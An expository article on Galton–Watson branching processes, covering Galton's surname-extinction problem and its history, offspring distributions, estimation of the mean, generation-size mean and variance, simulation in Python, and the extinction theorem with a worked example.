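# Galton–Watson branching processes: growth, extinction and the threshold at one offspring per individual

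## Galton's question about family names and the model that answers it

A Galton–Watson process is a model of a population in which each individual independently leaves a random number of offspring. It is the oldest and simplest of the branching processes, a family of models for anything that produces more of its own kind, and it is used to calculate how fast such a population grows on average and how likely it is to die out. Its name comes from a puzzle about surnames, but geneticists have also applied it to mutant genes, physicists to neutrons in uranium, and epidemiologists to the first cases of an outbreak.

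The English polymath Francis Galton published the question in 1873 as Problem 4001 of the *Educational Times*, which printed mathematical problems for its readers to solve. Jagers (2009) reprints the wording in *Some Notes on the History of Branching Processes, from my Perspective*. In the problem, a large number of men, each with a different surname, settle a district. In every generation, fixed percentages of the men have zero, one, two, three, four or five sons who reach adulthood. Galton asked what proportion of the surnames would have disappeared after r generations, and how many surnames would then have any given number of bearers.

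The families of eminent men seemed to be dying out at the time, and some writers had concluded that comfort and intellect make people less fertile. Galton thought this hasty, as he explained in the preface to his 1874 paper with Watson, *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families*. The botanist Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out that families, prominent or not, are always dying out by ordinary chance. Until somebody works out how many names would be lost by chance alone, a list of lost names is no evidence about anyone's fertility. Galton had tried to calculate the number by starting with 10,000 imaginary persons and rounding to whole people at each step, but gave up after a few steps because the labour was intolerable. He published the problem, and after the first reader to answer got it wrong, he turned to a friend, the clergyman and mathematician Henry William Watson.

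A growing nation can lose most of its family names because the growth and the losses occur in different families. Each name starts with a single bearer. If he has no sons, the name dies out, even though his neighbours' sons keep up the population under their own names.

Watson worked out how many surnames would die out in two invented populations. In the first, a man is equally likely to have no sons, one or two, so the number of men stays level on average. Watson and Galton found that about two-thirds of the surnames disappeared within five generations. In the second, men have up to five sons and 1.25 on average. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, lists the losses from 1,000 original surnames: 237 in the first generation, 109 in the second, 65 in the third, falling to 6 in the tenth. In total, 533 surnames disappear over the ten generations, even though the expected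 number of men grows more than ninefold. Most of the losses come early because a name may then have only one or two bearers, whereas a name that survives the first few generations usually has enough to be fairly safe.

### The model, step by step

Galton's settlers are a special case of a process that requires very few assumptions. The version below follows Žitković's *Branching processes* (2019), with slightly different notation.

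1. The population begins with one founder. Write Z_n for the number of individuals in generation n, so that Z_0 = 1.
2. The founder leaves a random number of offspring and drops out of the count. The number is 0 with probability p_0, 1 with probability p_1, 2 with probability p_2, and so on. These probabilities add up to one, and together they form the offspring distribution.
3. Every member of the next generation draws a number of offspring from the same distribution, without regard to what anyone else has drawn, and drops out in turn.
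4. The size of each new generation is the sum of those draws. If X_1, X_2, and so on are the offspring numbers of the individuals in generation n, then

   Z_{n+1} = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_{Z_n}.

5. If Z_n is ever 0, the sum has no terms, so Z_{n+1} is 0 as well, and so is every later generation. Zero is a state that the population can enter but never leave.

Žitković compares the branching process with a random walk, in which a walker tosses one coin at every step. In the branching process, each individual rolls a many-sided die, and the results determine how many dice are rolled in the next round. This feedback between rounds produces the model's interesting behaviour.

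In the surname problem, an individual is a man and his offspring are the sons who live to adulthood. Daughters are not counted because they did not pass on the name. Each of the N original surnames has one founder, who forms a separate line with all his descendants. When N is large, the proportion of surnames lost after r generations will be close to the probability that a single line is extinct by generation r, so modelling one founder is enough to answer a question about a nation.

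As Cosma Shalizi explains in his notes *Branching Processes*, the descendants of any individual in any generation form a new branching process with the same offspring distribution as the original, regardless of what came before. In the model, a man whose family name has lasted six centuries therefore has the same prospects as the founder of a new family.

### Four assumptions

The first assumption is that individuals are discrete, so the population is always a whole number. A model that treats the population as a smooth quantity growing at 25% per generation can never reach zero, however small the starting amount. Jagers points out that, for this reason, the deterministic population theory of the nineteenth century could not have explained how names disappear in a growing population.

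The second assumption is independence, probably the one that real populations violate most. Knowing how many sons one man has must not help predict how many his brother or neighbour has. A famine that strikes every household at once breaks this assumption, and so does competition for land. Jagers defends independence as a proper idealisation but grants that it is far from reality.

Third, every man has the same offspring distribution. Sons from large families are no more fertile than other men, and wealth does not affect how many sons a man is likely to have. Men differ in their number of sons only by chance.

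The last assumption is that the distribution does not change over time. Watson and Galton expected accurate statistics to show some variation as a nation progressed or declined, but judged it too slow to spoil the general conclusions. They also ignored the overlap of generations, treating all of a man's sons as though they were born at the same time. The model's unit of time is therefore the generation, and converting its results into years requires a further assumption about how long a generation lasts.

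Watson's confidence that reproduction stays steady seems a little too strong over long periods. In a note of 1845, the French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had already argued from history that the average number of offspring could not have been constant. He counted about 200 generations in historical times and doubted that the earth had become much more populous. Over that many generations, a fixed average above one would have produced enormous growth, and a fixed average below one would have left nobody alive. He concluded that the average must have been sometimes above one and sometimes below.

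### The mean, the variance and three regimes

Two numbers summarise an offspring distribution well enough for most purposes. The mean offspring number is

m = p_1 + 2p_2 + 3p_3 + …

and the offspring variance, which measures how widely individuals differ around that mean, is

σ² = p_0(0 − m)² + p_1(1 − m)² + p_2(2 − m)² + …

A process is subcritical if its mean m is below one, critical if m equals one, and supercritical if m is above one. Watson's first population is critical and his second is supercritical. The labels describe the average individual and do not predict how a particular line will fare. Many lines in a supercritical population die out, and a subcritical line can grow for a while.

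The central result is the extinction theorem, which Mitov (2011), in *Branching Stochastic Processes*, states in the form that Steffensen proved. A line is certain to die out if m is at or below one, and has a positive chance of surviving for ever if m is above one. The one trivial exception, which Corral and Font-Clos (2012), in *Criticality and self-organization in branching processes*, call "extremely boring", is the case where every individual leaves exactly one offspring. Then m equals one and the line goes on for ever with a single member in each generation.

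### A running example

A small supercritical case is easy to follow by hand. Let an individual leave no offspring with probability 1/4, one with probability 1/4, and two with probability 1/2. Žitković sets this distribution as an exercise about bacteria: in each unit of time a bacterium dies, stays as it is, or splits in two. The mean is

m = 1/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 1.25,

and the variance is σ² = 0.6875. Watson's second population has the same mean but a larger variance, 0.9375, because some of his men have three, four or five sons.

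A four-sided die can simulate the example. A roll of 1 means no offspring, a roll of 2 means one, and a roll of 3 or 4 means two. Suppose the founder, A, rolls a 4 and leaves two offspring, B and C. Then B rolls a 1 and leaves none, while C rolls a 3 and leaves two, D and E. In the next round, D rolls a 2 and leaves one offspring, F, while E rolls a 1 and leaves none.

```
Gen. 0      Gen. 1      Gen. 2      Gen. 3

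            ┌── B
A ──────────┤
            │           ┌── D ───── F
            └── C ──────┤
                        └── E

Z_0 = 1     Z_1 = 2     Z_2 = 2     Z_3 = 1
```

The generation sizes are 1, 2, 2, 1. Although the odds favour growth, after three rounds the line is back to a single individual, F. With probability 1/4 the next roll is a 1 and the line goes extinct. Otherwise, F's offspring continue the line just as A's did.

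Because the draws are independent, the probability of this exact tree is the product of the probabilities of the five rolls: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/256. The fullest possible tree, in which everybody leaves two offspring and the generation sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8, has probability 1/128. With probability 1/4, A rolls a 1 and leaves no offspring. The average size of the third generation over all possible trees is just under two, but few trees look much like the average.

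### Who solved it, and how often

Bienaymé, an inspector general of finances, had the answer 28 years before Galton asked the question. He presented it to the Société Philomatique in Paris on 29 March 1845, and the summary survives in English translation. *De la loi de multiplication et de la durée des familles* treats all three cases correctly. When the mean number of sons is below one, families die out. When it equals one, they still die out, but more slowly. For example, if each man had equal chances of two sons or none, about five families in a hundred would remain after eleven or twelve centuries. When the mean is above one, the probability of extinction approaches a limit below one. Bienaymé also saw that many families could vanish within a few centuries while the number of men multiplied.

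Bienaymé did not publish a proof. He promised a fuller memoir, but historians have never found it. His friend Antoine Augustin Cournot published a proof in an 1847 book, framed as a gambling problem that Simkin and Roychowdhury retell in *Re-inventing Willis*. A gambler with one écu buys a lottery ticket that pays back 0, 1, 2 or more écus, spends all the winnings on new tickets, and keeps repeating this. The problem is to find the chance that the gambler eventually goes bankrupt. The coins correspond to individuals and bankruptcy to extinction. Cournot fully worked out the case in which a ticket pays at most two écus, and found that the threshold lies where the expected winnings equal the price of the ticket. A footnote in the book mentions the similarity to Bienaymé's family problem, and Jagers thinks it plausible that the argument was Bienaymé's own.

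Nobody built on either work. Seneta, in *Bienaymé, Irenée-Jules*, attributes this partly to Bienaymé's modesty and partly to his position outside the universities, which left him without students to carry on his ideas. So Watson and Galton started afresh when they published in 1874. Watson's method was sound and is still standard, but he wrongly concluded from it that every surname must disappear.

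The correction took more than fifty years and came from genetics. In 1922 Ronald Fisher studied the fate of a single mutant gene, which is the same problem as the survival of a surname. J. B. S. Haldane got the theory essentially right in 1927 and approximated the chance that a slightly favourable mutation survives. The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang, who belonged to a prominent family that was dying out, posed Galton's surname problem again in a Danish journal in 1929, and J. F. Steffensen published a full solution there in 1930. According to Corral and Font-Clos, Steffensen did not know of the work of Galton, Watson or Haldane.

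The next advance came from nuclear physics. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases two or three more, each of which may escape or split another nucleus, so a chain reaction is a branching process with neutrons as individuals. David Hawkins and Stanislaw Ulam rederived the theory at Los Alamos in 1944, apparently unaware of the earlier work, and extended it to the total number of neutrons a reaction produces. In Moscow, Andrei Kolmogorov and N. A. Dmitriev introduced the term "branching process" in 1947. Soviet authorities classified the thesis of Kolmogorov's student B. A. Sevastyanov while he was still writing it. Jagers relates that a KGB officer took it out of a library safe each morning and that Sevastyanov had to return it at five. David Kendall, a historian of the subject, remarked in 1966 that mathematicians had rediscovered the extinction theorem "over and over again". He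 did not yet know that Bienaymé had stated it first.

Theodore Harris, who worked at the RAND Corporation, wrote the first definitive book on branching processes in 1963. He also coined the name "Galton–Watson process", as Athreya and Ney recount in *T. E. Harris and branching processes* (2011). Chris Heyde and Eugene Seneta drew attention to Bienaymé's note in the 1970s, and many authors now write "Bienaymé–Galton–Watson process" to credit him. Mitov uses the longer name, as does *Galton-Watson trees with first ancestor interaction* (2022), although its title has the shorter one.

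## Choosing an offspring distribution and computing expected growth

To apply the model to a real population, one has to decide what an individual is, what counts as its offspring, and where one generation ends and the next begins. These choices are somewhat flexible, but offspring must be the same kind of thing as their parents and be counted at the same stage of life.

In his surname problem, which he repeated in *Natural Inheritance*, Galton counted only the sons who reach adult life. Counting every boy at birth would make the mean too high, because boys who die young never become fathers. In an exercise by Žitković, every individual has exactly three children, each of whom survives to reproductive age with probability p. The mean offspring number is 3p rather than 3, so the line is certain to die out if p is 1/3 or less.

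For an infectious disease, the individual is an infected person and the offspring are the people they infect directly. The mean m is then what epidemiologists call the reproduction number, R. A generation is one step in the chain of transmission. Everyone who caught the disease from the first patient belongs to generation 1, whether they caught it after two days or ten, and people from different generations may fall ill on the same day.

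Neutrons need more care, because a neutron can bounce around for some time before anything happens to it. *The criticality of multiplicative processes* (2018) follows each neutron until it causes a fission, and assigns the neutrons from that fission to the next generation. A neutron leaves no offspring if it is absorbed first or escapes from the uranium. Simkin and Roychowdhury liken the escaping neutron to a man without sons. Reactor physicists have their own symbol for the mean. *Limit theorems for the neutron transport equation* (2024) uses k_0, the ratio between the numbers of neutrons in two successive fission generations. A neutron near the edge escapes more easily than one in the middle, so using one offspring distribution for all neutrons is a simplification.

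### Five common distributions

A modeller can use recorded proportions as p_0, p_1, p_2 and so on, but a short record may contain none of the rare individuals with very many offspring. The alternative is to use a standard distribution whose mechanism resembles how the individuals reproduce.

In binary splitting, an individual either becomes two or dies. If it splits with probability p, the mean number of offspring is 2p and the variance is 4p(1 − p). This distribution suits dividing cells if the time step is long enough for every cell to split or die. The running example differs slightly because a bacterium may also stay as it is, which counts as leaving one offspring.

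The binomial distribution applies when each individual has a fixed number c of chances to reproduce, and each chance succeeds independently with probability p. Its mean is cp and its variance is cp(1 − p). One example is the number of sons in families with exactly two children. Another is the seismologist Michio Otsuka's earthquake model from the 1970s, which Corral and Font-Clos explain with dominoes. In the model, each patch of a geological fault has a fixed number of neighbours further along, and when it slips, it sets off each of them with the same probability.

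If the chances are very many and each is very unlikely to succeed, the binomial distribution turns into the Poisson distribution. The probability of j offspring is

p_j = e^(−m) m^j / j!

and both the mean and the variance are m. This is a reasonable first guess for a disease in which everybody meets many people and infects each of them with the same small probability.

The geometric distribution describes an individual that keeps reproducing until something stops it. Suppose that, however many offspring it has already had, it has another with probability a and stops with probability 1 − a. Then p_j = (1 − a)a^j, the mean is m = a/(1 − a), and the variance is m + m². This describes fairly well a patient who infects others at a steady rate and has the same chance of recovering each day, however long the illness has lasted.

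For diseases in which some patients infect far more people than others, epidemiologists mostly use the negative binomial distribution. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data* describes how it arises. Each infected person first draws a personal average from a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, and then infects a Poisson number of people with that average. If the overall mean is m, the variance is m + m²/k, where the dispersion parameter k measures how evenly people spread the disease. At k = 1 the distribution is geometric, and as k grows it approaches the Poisson. A small k means that a few superspreaders cause most of the infections. Everyone still has the same offspring distribution, as the model assumes, as long as they all draw from the same gamma distribution and nobody inherits an average from the person who infected them.

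Small values of k seem to be common. *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* cites a systematic review of research on the virus that causes COVID-19, in which 21 of 26 studies found significantly uneven transmission. Their estimates of k ranged from 0.01 to 0.72, and between 1% and 38% of infected people caused 80% of onward infections.

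The table gives each distribution the running example's mean of 1.25, so that only the shape differs.

| Distribution | Mean | Variance | Variance at m = 1.25 | Share with no offspring at m = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way splitting | 2p | 4p(1 − p) | 0.94 | 38% |
| Binomial, three chances | 3p | 3p(1 − p) | 0.73 | 20% |
| Poisson | m | m | 1.25 | 29% |
| Geometric | m | m + m² | 2.81 | 44% |
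| Negative binomial, k = 0.1 | m | m + m²/k | 16.88 | 77% |

All five populations have the same expected growth, although their chances of extinction differ. If the data include each individual's number of offspring, comparing the variance with the mean is a sensible first step in choosing a distribution. A variance well below the mean suggests the binomial, one close to it the Poisson, and one well above it the geometric or negative binomial.

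### Estimating m from a family tree

The usual estimate of m, which Theodore Harris introduced, is the number of children in the record divided by the number of parents:

m̂ = (Z_1 + Z_2 + … + Z_n) / (Z_0 + Z_1 + … + Z_{n−1}).

"Parents" here includes individuals who left no offspring. The formula needs only the generation sizes, and a complete family tree would not improve the estimate. Schuhmacher, Sturm and Zähle (2014), in *On qualitative robustness of the Lotka–Nagaev estimator for the offspring mean*, point out that the formula gives the maximum likelihood estimate, roughly the value of m that best fits the record, with either kind of data. The maximum likelihood estimate of the variance requires more detailed data than the generation sizes, except under two-way splitting, according to Braunsteins, Hautphenne and Minuesa (2020), in *Parameter estimation in branching processes with almost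 sure extinction*.

The small tree that began with founder A had generation sizes 1, 2, 2, 1. The estimate counts B to F as children and A to E as parents, which gives 5/5 = 1. The denominator excludes F because its offspring are still to come, and including it would treat it as having none. A cruder method, the Lotka–Nagaev estimator, divides the size of the last generation by the size of the one before it and gives 1/2. Schuhmacher and colleagues note that it may be the only possible choice when observation is brief.

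The true mean is 1.25, so both estimates are too low, but five parents are too few to show whether the mean is above one. The average of N independent offspring numbers has a standard error of σ/√N, which is 0.37 for the running example with N = 5. The range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from about 0.3 to 1.7, which includes means for populations that are certain to die out and for populations that grow quickly. It would take a record of about 44 parents for a mean of 1.25 to be two standard errors above one. A single founder's line takes more than eleven generations, on average, to supply that many. With the negative binomial distribution in the table, the number rises to 1,080 parents. These figures are rough because the number of parents in a branching process is itself random.

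*Self-normalized Cramer moderate deviations for a supercritical Galton-Watson process* (2021) shows how to test a proposed value of m without knowing σ² when there is a long record of a growing population. The test estimates the noise from the variation in growth ratios between successive generations, giving more weight to large generations.

Watching one line for longer does not always help. The Harris estimate can also take the form

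m̂ = 1 + (Z_n − Z_0) / (Z_0 + Z_1 + … + Z_{n−1}),

because most of the terms in the two sums are the same. An extinct line has Z_n = 0, so its estimate is always below one, even if the population it came from has a mean of 1.25. A line whose latest generation is larger than its first always gives an estimate above one. From a single short line, then, one learns little beyond whether it happened to grow.

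In the supercritical case, the estimate converges to the true m if the line survives. In the subcritical case, Braunsteins and colleagues proved that among lines that have survived for a long time, the estimate converges to one, whatever the true mean. The rearranged formula makes this plausible. A subcritical line that has avoided extinction usually stays small, so Z_n − Z_0 stays small while the number of parents keeps rising. Conservation biologists often study an endangered population because it is still alive, so a species heading for extinction could appear stable. Braunsteins and colleagues constructed two alternative estimators that converge to the true mean. *Consistent estimation in subcritical birth-and-death processes* (2025) extends the correction to the probabilities of leaving particular numbers of offspring.

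Outbreaks present a similar difficulty. In simulated epidemics that began in six Italian provinces, *Redefining and estimating the early-phase reproduction ratio for epidemic outbreaks* found that estimates of the reproduction ratio, R, from small outbreaks were noisy and tended to be too high, since outbreaks that die out tend to go unnoticed. Estimates can also be too high when surveillance misses the first few generations, because the children are counted without all of their parents. Brizzi, O'Driscoll and Dorigatti (2022), in *Refining Reproduction Number Estimates to Account for Unobserved Generations of Infection*, proposed reconstructing the missing generations from the outbreak's exponential growth. Where records permit, it is safer to pool many lines, including extinct ones. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* warns that even a well-estimated R may describe an outbreak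 poorly when there are few cases.

### The mean and variance of generation size

Once m is known, the expected size of a generation follows quickly. Write E[Z_n] for the average of Z_n over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities. If generation n has z members, the next generation is the sum of z offspring numbers that each average m, so its expected size is zm. For example, 1,000 bacteria in the running example have 1,250 successors on average. Averaging over the possible values of z gives

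E[Z_{n+1}] = m E[Z_n].

Each generation therefore multiplies the expected size by m. Since Z_0 = 1, the expected sizes are 1, m, m², and in general

E[Z_n] = m^n.

This derivation does not require individuals to reproduce independently. If brothers tended to have similar numbers of sons but the average remained m, the expected size would still be m^n.

Independence does matter for the variance, which the lecture notes *Probability Models* derive by the same one-generation step. Write V_n for the variance of Z_n. Two things spread out the size of generation n + 1. One is the existing uncertainty about generation n, which reproduction magnifies by a factor of m, and so by m² in the variance. The other is fresh randomness, because each of the m^n individuals expected in generation n adds σ². Together,

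V_{n+1} = m² V_n + σ² m^n.

The founder's generation has exactly one member, so V_0 = 0. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

V_1 = σ²

V_2 = σ²(m + m²)

V_3 = σ²(m² + m³ + m⁴)

and so on. Adding up the powers of m produces the general formula

V_n = σ² m^(n−1) (m^n − 1)/(m − 1).

When m = 1, every power of m is one, so the variance is nσ². *Branching Process* (2021) derives the same result by differentiating generating functions. Any printed version of the formula is worth checking at n = 1, where the variance must be σ². The formula in Žitković's notes fails this check because its index is one generation ahead.

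For the running example, m = 1.25 and σ² = 0.6875. The expected size of generation 10 is 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3. The variance is 0.6875 × 1.25^9 × (1.25^10 − 1)/0.25, or about 170, so the standard deviation is about 13.1.

| Generation | Expected size | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 9.31 | 13.05 |
| 20 | 86.7 | 127.9 |

By generation 5 the standard deviation is larger than the mean, and it stays larger, eventually settling at about 1.48 times the mean. The population's size therefore does not become more predictable in relative terms as it grows. Starting with more founders does make it more predictable, because their lines are independent. With 100 founders, both the mean and the variance are multiplied by 100, so the expected size of generation 10 becomes 931 with a standard deviation of about 131, or 14% of the mean.

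### Why the expectation misleads

The average size of 9.3 is a poor guide to what will happen to a line with a single founder. In the running example, about 49% of lines are extinct by generation 10, and the median size is only 2. The average is much higher than the median because some lines have dozens of members.

The gap is widest at m = 1, where the expected size is one in every generation, although every line eventually dies out. Watson and Galton described this as a graph of two curves that start from the same point, with the male population staying level while the number of surviving surnames keeps falling.

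The geometric distribution with mean one shows how these facts fit together. An individual leaves no offspring with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4, two with probability 1/8, and so on. *Probability Models* gives the exact probability that a line is extinct by generation n as n/(n + 1). The line therefore survives with probability 1/(n + 1), and surviving lines have n + 1 members on average, so the expected size across all lines is always one. By generation 9, one line in ten survives, with an average of ten members, and by generation 99, one in a hundred survives, with an average of a hundred.

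A constant expectation also does not keep the total population level, because the variance, nσ² per founder, grows with every generation. In the geometric case σ² is 2, so a settlement of 1,000 founders has an expected size of 1,000 in generation 99 but a standard deviation of about 445. As Corral and Font-Clos put it, extinction is the only stable state. Given enough generations, all 1,000 lines would disappear, even though the expected population in any fixed generation is still 1,000.

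### Simulating the process

Simulation is a good way to check these calculations, and for more complicated models it is often the only practical method. Each step needs as many random offspring numbers as there are individuals alive:

1. Start with Z = 1.
2. Draw Z separate offspring numbers from the chosen distribution and add them up. The sum is the new value of Z.
3. Repeat step 2 for the required number of generations, and record every size. Once Z is 0 it stays at 0.
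4. Repeat the whole run many times and average over all the runs, including those that ended in extinction.

In Python, the running example takes a few lines:

```python
import random

def run(generations):
    sizes = [1]
    for _ in range(generations):
        draws = random.choices([0, 1, 2], weights=[1, 1, 2], k=sizes[-1])
        sizes.append(sum(draws))
    return sizes

runs = [run(10) for _ in range(10_000)]
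print(sum(r[-1] for r in runs) / len(runs))
```

The printed average should be close to 9.3. Its standard error is about 0.13 with 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs it would be 1.3, so an average of 7 or 11 would not be unusual.

The easiest mistake is to leave out the extinct runs. The surviving runs average about 18.2 individuals in generation 10, nearly twice the correct figure. Selecting survivors is legitimate if the question is about survivors. *Inferring pandemic growth rates from sequence data*, for instance, keeps only simulated outbreaks that did not die out early, because its subject is emerging epidemics. But the average of such runs does not estimate m^n.

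Another mistake is to draw a single offspring number and multiply it by Z, which gives everybody in a generation the same number of offspring. The average is still 9.3, so checking it does not reveal the mistake. However, the whole population now dies out whenever the draw is 0, which happens with probability 1/4 in each generation. About 94% of the runs are extinct by generation 10 instead of 49%, and the standard deviation is about 57 instead of 13. Comparing the spread and the number of extinctions with theory, as well as the mean, would reveal the mistake.

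Critical processes require far more simulation runs than one might expect. If 100 lines are simulated to generation 99 with the geometric distribution and m = 1, the expected size is one, but there is a 37% chance that all 100 lines are extinct and the simulated average is zero. A cap on the population, which programmers often add to save memory, makes the simulated mean drift downwards even when the offspring distribution is correct, because it cuts down the few very large lines that keep the average at one.

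## Computing the probability of extinction

About 49% of lines in the running example are extinct by generation 10. A simulation can estimate that figure, but a short calculation gives it exactly, along with the chance that a line ever dies out. The calculation uses the fact that a line dies out if and only if the lines of all the founder's offspring die out.

Each offspring founds a line just like the original, so its line dies out with the same probability, q. If the founder leaves two offspring, both of their lines die out with probability q², because they are independent. With j offspring the probability is q^j, and with none it is 1. Weighting these cases by their probabilities gives

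q = p_0 + p_1 q + p_2 q² + …

Steffensen (1933), in *Deux problèmes du Calcul des Probabilités*, credits this equation to Erlang, who did not know the complete solution. The equation always has the solution q = 1, because the offspring probabilities add up to one, but it often has another solution between 0 and 1. Erlang apparently believed that the smaller solution is the probability of extinction when the mean number of offspring is above one. Steffensen agreed and proved it by calculating the probability of extinction one generation at a time.

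### The generating function

The right-hand side of the equation, with a general number s in place of q, is the generating function of the offspring distribution:

f(s) = p_0 + p_1 s + p_2 s² + …

For s between 0 and 1, it has a concrete meaning. Suppose that each bacterium is blue with probability s, independently of the others. If a bacterium has j offspring, they are all blue with probability s^j. So f(s) is the probability that a bacterium has no offspring of any other colour, which includes the case where it has no offspring at all. In the running example,

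f(s) = 1/4 + s/4 + s²/2.

Three facts about f are enough for most of what follows:

- f(0) = p_0, because every other term contains a factor of s.
- f(1) = 1, because the probabilities add up to one.
- f'(1) = m. The slope of f at s is f'(s) = p_1 + 2p_2 s + 3p_3 s² + …, and setting s = 1 turns this into the formula for the mean.

Corral and Font-Clos point out that the graph of f can take few shapes. None of the coefficients of f is negative, so neither f nor its slope ever falls as s goes from 0 to 1. A curve whose slope never falls is called convex.

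Generating functions are useful because they turn the addition of independent numbers into multiplication. Two bacteria have only blue offspring between them with probability f(s)², which in the running example is

f(s)² = 1/16 + s/8 + 5s²/16 + s³/4 + s⁴/4.

The coefficient of s², 5/16, is the probability that the two bacteria leave exactly two offspring in total. Likewise, the total number of offspring of z individuals has the generating function f(s)^z.

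### Applying f again and again

Write f_n(s) for the generating function of Z_n, the size of generation n. Since the founder's offspring make up generation 1, f_1 is just f. To find f_{n+1}, suppose that the founder leaves j offspring. The descendants of each of them, n generations later, have the generating function f_n(s). The j groups are independent, so their total has the generating function f_n(s)^j. Averaging over j gives

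f_{n+1}(s) = p_0 + p_1 f_n(s) + p_2 f_n(s)² + … = f(f_n(s)).

The generating function f_n of Z_n is therefore f applied n times. In *Branching Processes and Generating Functions*, Ma (2026) also proves this by counting the offspring of generation n, which gives f_{n+1}(s) = f_n(f(s)).

Two applications of f in the running example give

f_2(s) = (11 + 4s + 9s² + 4s³ + 4s⁴)/32.

A line therefore has no members in generation 2 with probability 11/32, one with probability 4/32, two with probability 9/32, three with probability 4/32, and four with probability 4/32. The average is 50/32 = 1.5625, which matches the expected 1.25².

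The polynomials soon become unmanageable, and by generation 10 the highest power is s^1024. Fortunately, the chance of extinction requires only the constant term, which is the value at s = 0. Let q_n be the probability that a line is extinct by generation n. Then q_0 = 0, and

q_{n+1} = f(q_n).

To find the chance of extinction by any generation, start at 0 and apply f that many times.

Watson and Galton used this shortcut for binomial distributions and noted that it took only minutes with a table of logarithms. It works equally well for every other offspring distribution, but Watson did not use it for the population in which a man is equally likely to have no sons, one or two. Instead, he expanded a polynomial up to the sixteenth power to reach generation 5. Watson and Galton give the resulting share of lost surnames as 0.67528. Starting at 0 and applying (1 + s + s²)/3 five times gives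 0.67746, so Watson probably made a small arithmetic error.

### The extinction theorem

The extinction probability q is the smallest root of s = f(s) between 0 and 1. Unless every individual leaves exactly one offspring, q equals 1 when m is at most one and is below 1 when m is above one.

*Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) proves the first part in a few lines. With the reasons filled in, the argument is:

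1. The sequence q_1, q_2, q_3, … never falls, because a line that is extinct by generation n is still extinct in generation n + 1. The sequence also cannot exceed 1, so it approaches a limit, and this limit is q.
2. The limit is a root. In q_{n+1} = f(q_n), the left side approaches q and the right side approaches f(q), because f is continuous. So q = f(q).
3. No root is smaller. Let r be any root between 0 and 1. The sequence starts at 0, which is not above r. If q_n is not above r, then q_{n+1} = f(q_n) is not above f(r), because f never falls, and f(r) is r. The sequence therefore never passes r, and neither does its limit.

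Ma's version of the theorem gives the extinction probability q as the smallest positive root, which is correct only if p_0 is above zero. If p_0 is zero, every individual leaves at least one offspring, so the line cannot die out and q is 0.

The second part follows from convexity. Suppose first that m is at most one and that individuals do not all leave exactly one offspring. Then the slope of f is less than 1 for 0 ≤ s < 1, so f(s) − s decreases as s increases. Since this difference is 0 at s = 1, it is positive for every smaller s. The equation f(s) = s therefore has no root below 1, and q = 1.

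Now suppose that m is above one. The slope of f at s = 1 is then greater than 1, so f(s) is smaller than s just to the left of that point. At s = 0, f(s) is p_0, which is at least 0, so f(s) must equal s at some point below 1. A mean above one also requires some individuals to leave two or more offspring, which makes f strictly convex. *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* (2015) notes that the equation f(s) = s then has at most two roots between 0 and 1. One is 1, and the other is q.

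Steffensen has a neat way to reach the same threshold with no calculus. Subtracting both sides of s = f(s) from 1 and dividing by 1 − s removes the root at 1 and leaves

1 = p_1 + p_2(1 + s) + p_3(1 + s + s²) + …

The right-hand side is 1 − p_0 at s = 0 and increases with s to m at s = 1. It can therefore equal 1 for some s < 1 only if m > 1.

Ma also gives an even shorter proof for m below one. The probability that generation n has any members is at most its expected size, m^n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. When m = 0.7, for instance, fewer than 3% of lines last to generation 10. This argument fails at m = 1, where the expected size is always one, so the critical case needs the convexity argument.

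The theorem does not cover how surviving lines behave, but *Galton-Watson Trees* shows that if p_0 is above zero, then with probability one a line either dies out or grows without limit. When a line has at most k members, the chance that none of them leaves any offspring is at least p_0^k. A line that kept returning to this size would face at least that chance of extinction each time, so it would eventually die out.

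### The picture

The theorem is easy to see on a graph of f(s) against s in the unit square, with a diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve f starts on the left side at height p_0 and bends upwards to the top right corner. Wherever it meets the diagonal, f(s) equals s.

If m is at most one, the curve stays above the diagonal until the two meet in the corner. If m is above one, the curve is steeper than the diagonal where they meet in the corner, so it lies below the diagonal just before the corner. The curve starts above the diagonal, or at its lower end if p_0 is 0, and meets the diagonal at exactly one other point, which is q.

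Applying f repeatedly traces a staircase on the same graph. The staircase starts at the bottom left corner and rises to the curve at height q_1. It then runs across to the diagonal and up to the curve again at height q_2, and so on. The steps shrink as they approach the first point where the curve meets the diagonal, and they never pass it. When m is above one, the staircase therefore never reaches the top right corner, although it can come very close if q is nearly 1.

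### The running example

Setting s = f(s) in the running example gives

s = 1/4 + s/4 + s²/2.

Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms gives 2s² − 3s + 1 = 0, or (2s − 1)(s − 1) = 0. The roots are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is the extinction probability, so q = 0.5. *Galton-Watson Trees* shows that when nobody leaves more than two offspring, q is p_0/p_2 if p_0 is smaller than p_2, and 1 otherwise, so there is no need to solve the quadratic each time. Here p_0/p_2 = (1/4)/(1/2) = 0.5, as before.

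Applying f repeatedly, starting from 0, is a slower way to find the same answer, but it also gives the probability of extinction by each generation. That probability is f(0) = 0.25 by the first generation and f(0.25) = 0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.344, by the second.

| Generation n | Extinct by generation n (q_n) | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.344 | 0.156 |
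| 3 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.427 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.448 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 0.462 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 0.472 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.480 | 0.020 |
| 9 | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.011 |

In the later rows, each distance is about three-quarters of the one before, because the slope of f at s = 1/2 is 0.75. The slope is also the mean number of offspring per individual in the lines that die out. *An introduction to Galton-Watson trees and their local limits* proves that these lines form a subcritical branching process in which an individual leaves j offspring with probability p_j q^(j−1). In the running example, an individual in this process has no offspring with probability 1/2, one with probability 1/4 and two with probability 1/4, so the mean is 0.75.

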